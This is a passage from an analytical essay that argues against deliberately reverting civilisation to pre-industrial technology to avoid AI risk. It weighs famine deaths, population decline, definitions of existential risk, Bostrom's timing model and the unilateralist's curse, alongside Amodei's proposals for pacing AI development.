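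Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. It adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave Amodei a commercial reason to look responsible.

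Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. That suspicion had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

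*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Amodei said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. He continued to call a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely.

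The following day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Each figure is the middle of a wide range of model results, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

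Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China, because the American lead is too short for the United States to gain that much time alone. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei for not explaining why he believes AI can be built safely, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two objections.

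Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, p₁ should be the risk that would remain after people had tried less drastic measures. Suppose that a slowdown reduced the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. With x and s still at 5 per cent, reversion would then lower the total risk only if the risk in the rerun were below 11.1 per cent, or below 5.6 per cent if permanent low technology also counts as a catastrophe.

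## The cost in lives and who may decide

A lower risk from AI would not be enough to justify reversion, because most people now alive depend on industry for their food. The world had about a billion people around 1800, when nearly all farming was pre-industrial, and it now has more than eight billion.

### How many people the land could feed

Much of the increase depends on synthetic fertiliser. Plants need nitrogen, but most cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, which they can use, and Carl Bosch developed the process on an industrial scale. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), around half of humanity now depends on synthetic fertiliser.

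The figure comes from Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues, who estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed nobody in 1900, 44 per cent of people in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Our World in Data assumes that the share has stayed at 48 per cent since then. Vaclav Smil's estimate of about 40 per cent around 2000 is similar, as is Rosa and Gabrielli's of 3.8 billion people in 2019. All of these estimates are rough, because better seeds, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests over the same period. Rich countries feed much of their grain to animals or turn it into fuel, so they could lose some fertiliser without anyone going hungry.

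A rough calculation shows what reversion would mean for a population of 8.2 billion:

1. If synthetic nitrogen disappeared and nothing else changed, farms could feed about 52 per cent of people, or 4.3 billion.

2. Reversion would also remove tractors, motor pumps, pesticides and the trucks and ships that carry food to cities. In 1900, before synthetic nitrogen but with railways and steamships, the population was about 1.65 billion, according to Our World in Data.

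3. Without railways and steamships either, the best guide is the billion people of 1800. Modern crop varieties would help, so suppose the land could feed two billion.

4. That leaves 6.2 billion people without food. If the limit is one billion, it leaves 7.2 billion.

These figures are past populations, not measured limits, and the world of 1800 could perhaps have fed more people than it had. But even the first step, removing only the fertiliser, would leave nearly four billion people unfed.

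Manure and beans could not fill the gap. Our World in Data explains that manure only returns nitrogen that was already in the farm's soil and fodder, and earlier societies had few animals to produce it. Beans and peas take nitrogen from the air, but in late nineteenth-century Western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Today's organic farms are misleading evidence, because much of the nitrogen in their manure originally came from synthetic fertiliser.

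The world's grain stores hold only a few months' supply, so a quick reversion would cause most of these deaths within a year or two. The toll would far exceed the 25 million people Hoover thought Germany would have to lose to become pastoral, and even the fifth of Cambodia's population who died under the Khmer Rouge.

### The slow route

Nobody would have to starve if the population fell first through low birth rates. With modern medicine, a population stays level when women have about 2.1 children each. If they have f children instead, each generation is f/2.1 times the size of the last. The number of generations needed to shrink from P people to K is:

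ln(P/K) / ln(2.1/f)

The table takes a generation as 30 years and starts from 8.2 billion people.

| Children per woman | Years to reach 2 billion | Years to reach 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 275 | 410 |
| 1.4 | 104 | 156 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 85 |

The real times would be longer, because the world has many young people who have not yet had children, and women worldwide still have more than two on average. Governments would have to keep birth rates low in every country for a century or more, including countries where people want large families. China's one-child policy, which officials sometimes enforced with compulsory abortions and sterilisations, lasted only about 35 years.

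A more basic problem is that fertiliser factories, hospitals and power stations would have to keep running until the population had fallen, so people could develop AI at any time during the decline. Somebody would have to prevent that by other means for perhaps 150 years. A world that managed this would already have the long pause that reversion was supposed to make unnecessary.

Birth rates would then have to rise sharply. In 2013 Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected studies of past societies and found that about a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Today about 4 per cent die before the age of 15. At the old death rates women would need more than four children each to keep the population level, so a society that had encouraged small families for generations would have to encourage large ones.

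Those child deaths would continue for as long as reversion lasted. In a steady population, annual births equal the population divided by life expectancy. With a billion people and a life expectancy of 30, about 33 million babies would be born each year, and roughly 15 million children would die. That is more than twice as many as die now, from a population about an eighth the size of today's. Boiling water and washing hands would save many of them. But if the land were already feeding as many people as it could, couples would have to have fewer children, or more people would die of other causes.

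### Permanent stagnation as a catastrophe

People who worry about AI mainly because it could destroy humanity's future have a further reason to reject permanent reversion, because it clearly meets Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined this as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential for desirable development. One of his four kinds is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets close to the highest feasible productivity and control over nature. It includes a collapse without recovery and technology that levels off for good.

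Reversion less clearly meets Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a world without civilisation, and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A pre-industrial farming world would have civilisation, and few people would say that Song China or Renaissance Florence had little or no value. But Ord also counts a society that renounces all further technological progress as a possible dystopia, because a natural disaster would eventually destroy it.

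*Existential catastrophe*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is global and irreversible, which excludes a temporary reversion. Ord's example in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books is also irreversible, because the collapse ruins the environment and makes recovery impossible.

In borderline cases, whether reversion counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. If reversion left humanity with an even chance of recovering, its potential would still exist, but about half the expected value of its future would be gone.

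Some longtermists go further and argue that never developing advanced AI would be a loss on the same scale as extinction, because without it people could not settle other star systems, end scarcity or protect themselves from every natural disaster. Bostrom estimated that the part of the universe people could reach might support at least 10^34 years of human life. A billion people living on Earth for the next billion years would live 10^18 years in total. If value is proportional to years lived, permanent reversion would preserve one part in 10^16 of what was possible, so the loss would be almost as great as from extinction.

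The premise that AI is necessary is doubtful, at least for some of these aims. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, without advanced AI. The mission did need rockets and computers, so it weakens the case against a ban on AI much more than the case against reversion. The conclusion also depends on treating the creation of more happy people as a benefit comparable to saving people who already exist, which many philosophers reject. There is also reason to re-examine a theory that treats a future with 10^18 years of human life as almost equivalent to extinction, since that is about three million times as many years as everyone now alive has left, at an average of 40 years each.

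### Views on which less would be lost

Anarcho-primitivists think people would gain by giving up modern life. John Zerzan, the best-known of them, argues that farming and the division of labour brought alienation and oppression, and that people should return to a life without organised violence or private property. Skeletons give this view some support, since early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. But a return to pre-industrial farming would keep most of what Zerzan objects to, including landlords, armies and hard labour in the fields. The world had only a few million people before farming, so a return to hunting and gathering would leave fewer than one person in a thousand alive. Forcing people to revert would also require the organised violence Zerzan opposes, on an enormous scale. Pacifist primitivists criticised Kaczynski for his bombings,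 and their view supports voluntary communities that live more simply.

Other people like the present human condition and see no need to change it. The forum contributor who imagined ten thousand years without AGI asked why people could not accept growing up, ageing and dying within about a century, as everyone always has. The contributor later gave up the idea, but only because it seemed unrealistic. A life like that is a reasonable thing to want, and is probably what most people expect for their grandchildren. But the imagined future kept modern medicine and today's limited AI, so the argument supports banning advanced AI but not reversion.

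The suffering of farm animals is a more serious argument for reversion. *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* points out that a collapse would greatly reduce the harm people do to animals on factory farms. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many of them spend their lives in cages or crowded sheds. Their feed is grown with synthetic nitrogen, so reversion would end most factory farming. Someone who gives animal suffering nearly the same weight as human suffering could conclude that this benefit outweighs even billions of human deaths.

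Of these views, only this one might support forced reversion, and it would do so whether or not AI was dangerous. However, laws against factory farming or cheap substitutes for meat would achieve the same aim without starving anyone. The post warns that some kinds of collapse could make animals suffer more, and people who later rebuilt industry could also rebuild factory farms.

Antinatalists think it is wrong to bring people into existence, usually because life contains so much suffering. They should find reversion a strange way to get the smaller population they might welcome, because it would need a high birth rate for as long as it lasted, and nearly half the children would die young. An industrial society where people choose to have few or no children fits antinatalism much better.

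A more widely held view is that we should help people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no duty to create more. On this view, the loss of 10^34 years of life is not a reason to oppose reversion or to prevent extinction, so only the danger to people who would be alive anyway matters. A quick reversion that cut the population to one or two billion would kill roughly 76 to 88 per cent of the people alive at the time. It would save more lives than it took only if AI were more likely than that to kill everyone within their lifetimes.

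### What delay costs people now alive

If advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, delaying it would also mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

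In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If AI goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the medical benefit. If AI extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, x would have to be below one third.

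Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. Let p₀ be the risk now, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it. The best waiting time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the formula gives zero or less, waiting does not help. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same pace, the best wait is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 per cent but falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is zero, because more people would die during the delay than the extra safety would save.

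Reversion does very badly by this measure. It would delay AI for centuries, so nobody now alive would benefit from it, and in the meantime safety research would stop and death rates would rise. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers study the actual system. He worries that even a short moratorium could become permanent.

In a preface to the LessWrong version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that his calculation sets aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that choosing the best date overall would mean considering other important factors too. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

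Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing nearly 97 per cent of people would be acceptable under the simple model if the rest could then live for 1,400 years. Someone replied in the same discussion that the model calculates only life expectancy, and that Bostrom's later models take some account of how people value extra years and who receives them. The critic's point still matters, because an average can hide who dies. It applies equally to reversion, which would kill most people now alive for the benefit of the survivors and their descendants. People who need insulin or dialysis would be among the first to die, as would the poor in cities that import their food.

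### The unilateralist's curse

Even someone who still favoured reversion after weighing all this would have to ask whether the decision was theirs to make. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why good intentions are not enough when several people could each act alone.

Suppose that each of five governments could impose reversion on the whole world, and that all five want only what is best for humanity. On a scale where anything below zero does net harm, the true value of reversion is −1. Each government's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A government acts if its estimate is positive, which requires an error greater than +1. The chance of this, p, is about 16 per cent. With N governments, the chance that at least one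 acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five governments, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 58 per cent. Most of the time at least four of the five judge correctly that reversion would be harmful, but their restraint does not prevent the harm if the fifth goes ahead.

| Number who could act alone | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
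| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |

The model assumes that the errors are independent. People who read the same books and forums tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more such people raises the danger less than the table suggests. But shared errors make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

The problem is worse when an act cannot be undone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody has been able to get rid of them. A government that imposed reversion by mistake would be in a far worse position, because most of the victims would be dead before anyone could correct the error.

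Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the bias. They could share their evidence, demand a higher estimated benefit, or accept a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together, and agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year. If people cannot hold a vote, they should act only if they think a majority would agree. Reversion would fail this test, since almost nobody proposes it, even on the forums where fear of AI is strongest.

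The same theory explains why even an agreed reversion would be hard to maintain. The curse also applies when any one party can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. If every country promised to stay pre-industrial, the one that most underestimated the danger of industry would be the first to break its promise.

The main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a strong habit of deference may have kept unilateral action too rare in the past. A simpler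 answer for reversion is that other people can reject a maverick's theory or argue about a leak, but they cannot opt out of a famine.

### The risk that AI developers impose

A reversionist can reply that AI developers have no better right to decide for everyone. A few companies are building systems that some of their own leaders consider dangerous, and billions of people who would bear the risk never agreed to it.

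This is a strong complaint, and the theory of the unilateralist's curse supports it. If several companies could build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first. Bostrom and colleagues add that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because some people who could have developed the ability chose not to after judging the project harmful. For example, many people who think advanced AI is too dangerous never founded a company to build it, so they would have no say in a vote among AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case in which two of three capable agents favour an initiative that nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose. They suggest that a vote of everyone affected might be morally better, but leave the question open.

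The complaint justifies stopping or regulating the developers, but not causing farmers in Bangladesh to starve. The farmers are not building AI and would be victims of both the developers and the reversionists. Under most accounts of self-defence, people may use force against the source of a threat, but only as much as they need, and killing bystanders is much harder to justify.

If AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about 1.6 billion, whereas quick reversion would kill 6.2 to 7.2 billion. Counting future generations could change the result, but only if reversion made their survival more likely. On the break-even calculation, that is far from certain.

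A worldwide vote could partly answer the objection to acting alone. Voters could approve a pause on AI, see how it worked and repeal it later, without anyone having to die. They could also approve reversion, but a majority has no obvious right to deprive everyone else of food. A reversion meant to be permanent would also bind people born a thousand years later, who would have had no vote and no practical way to reverse it.
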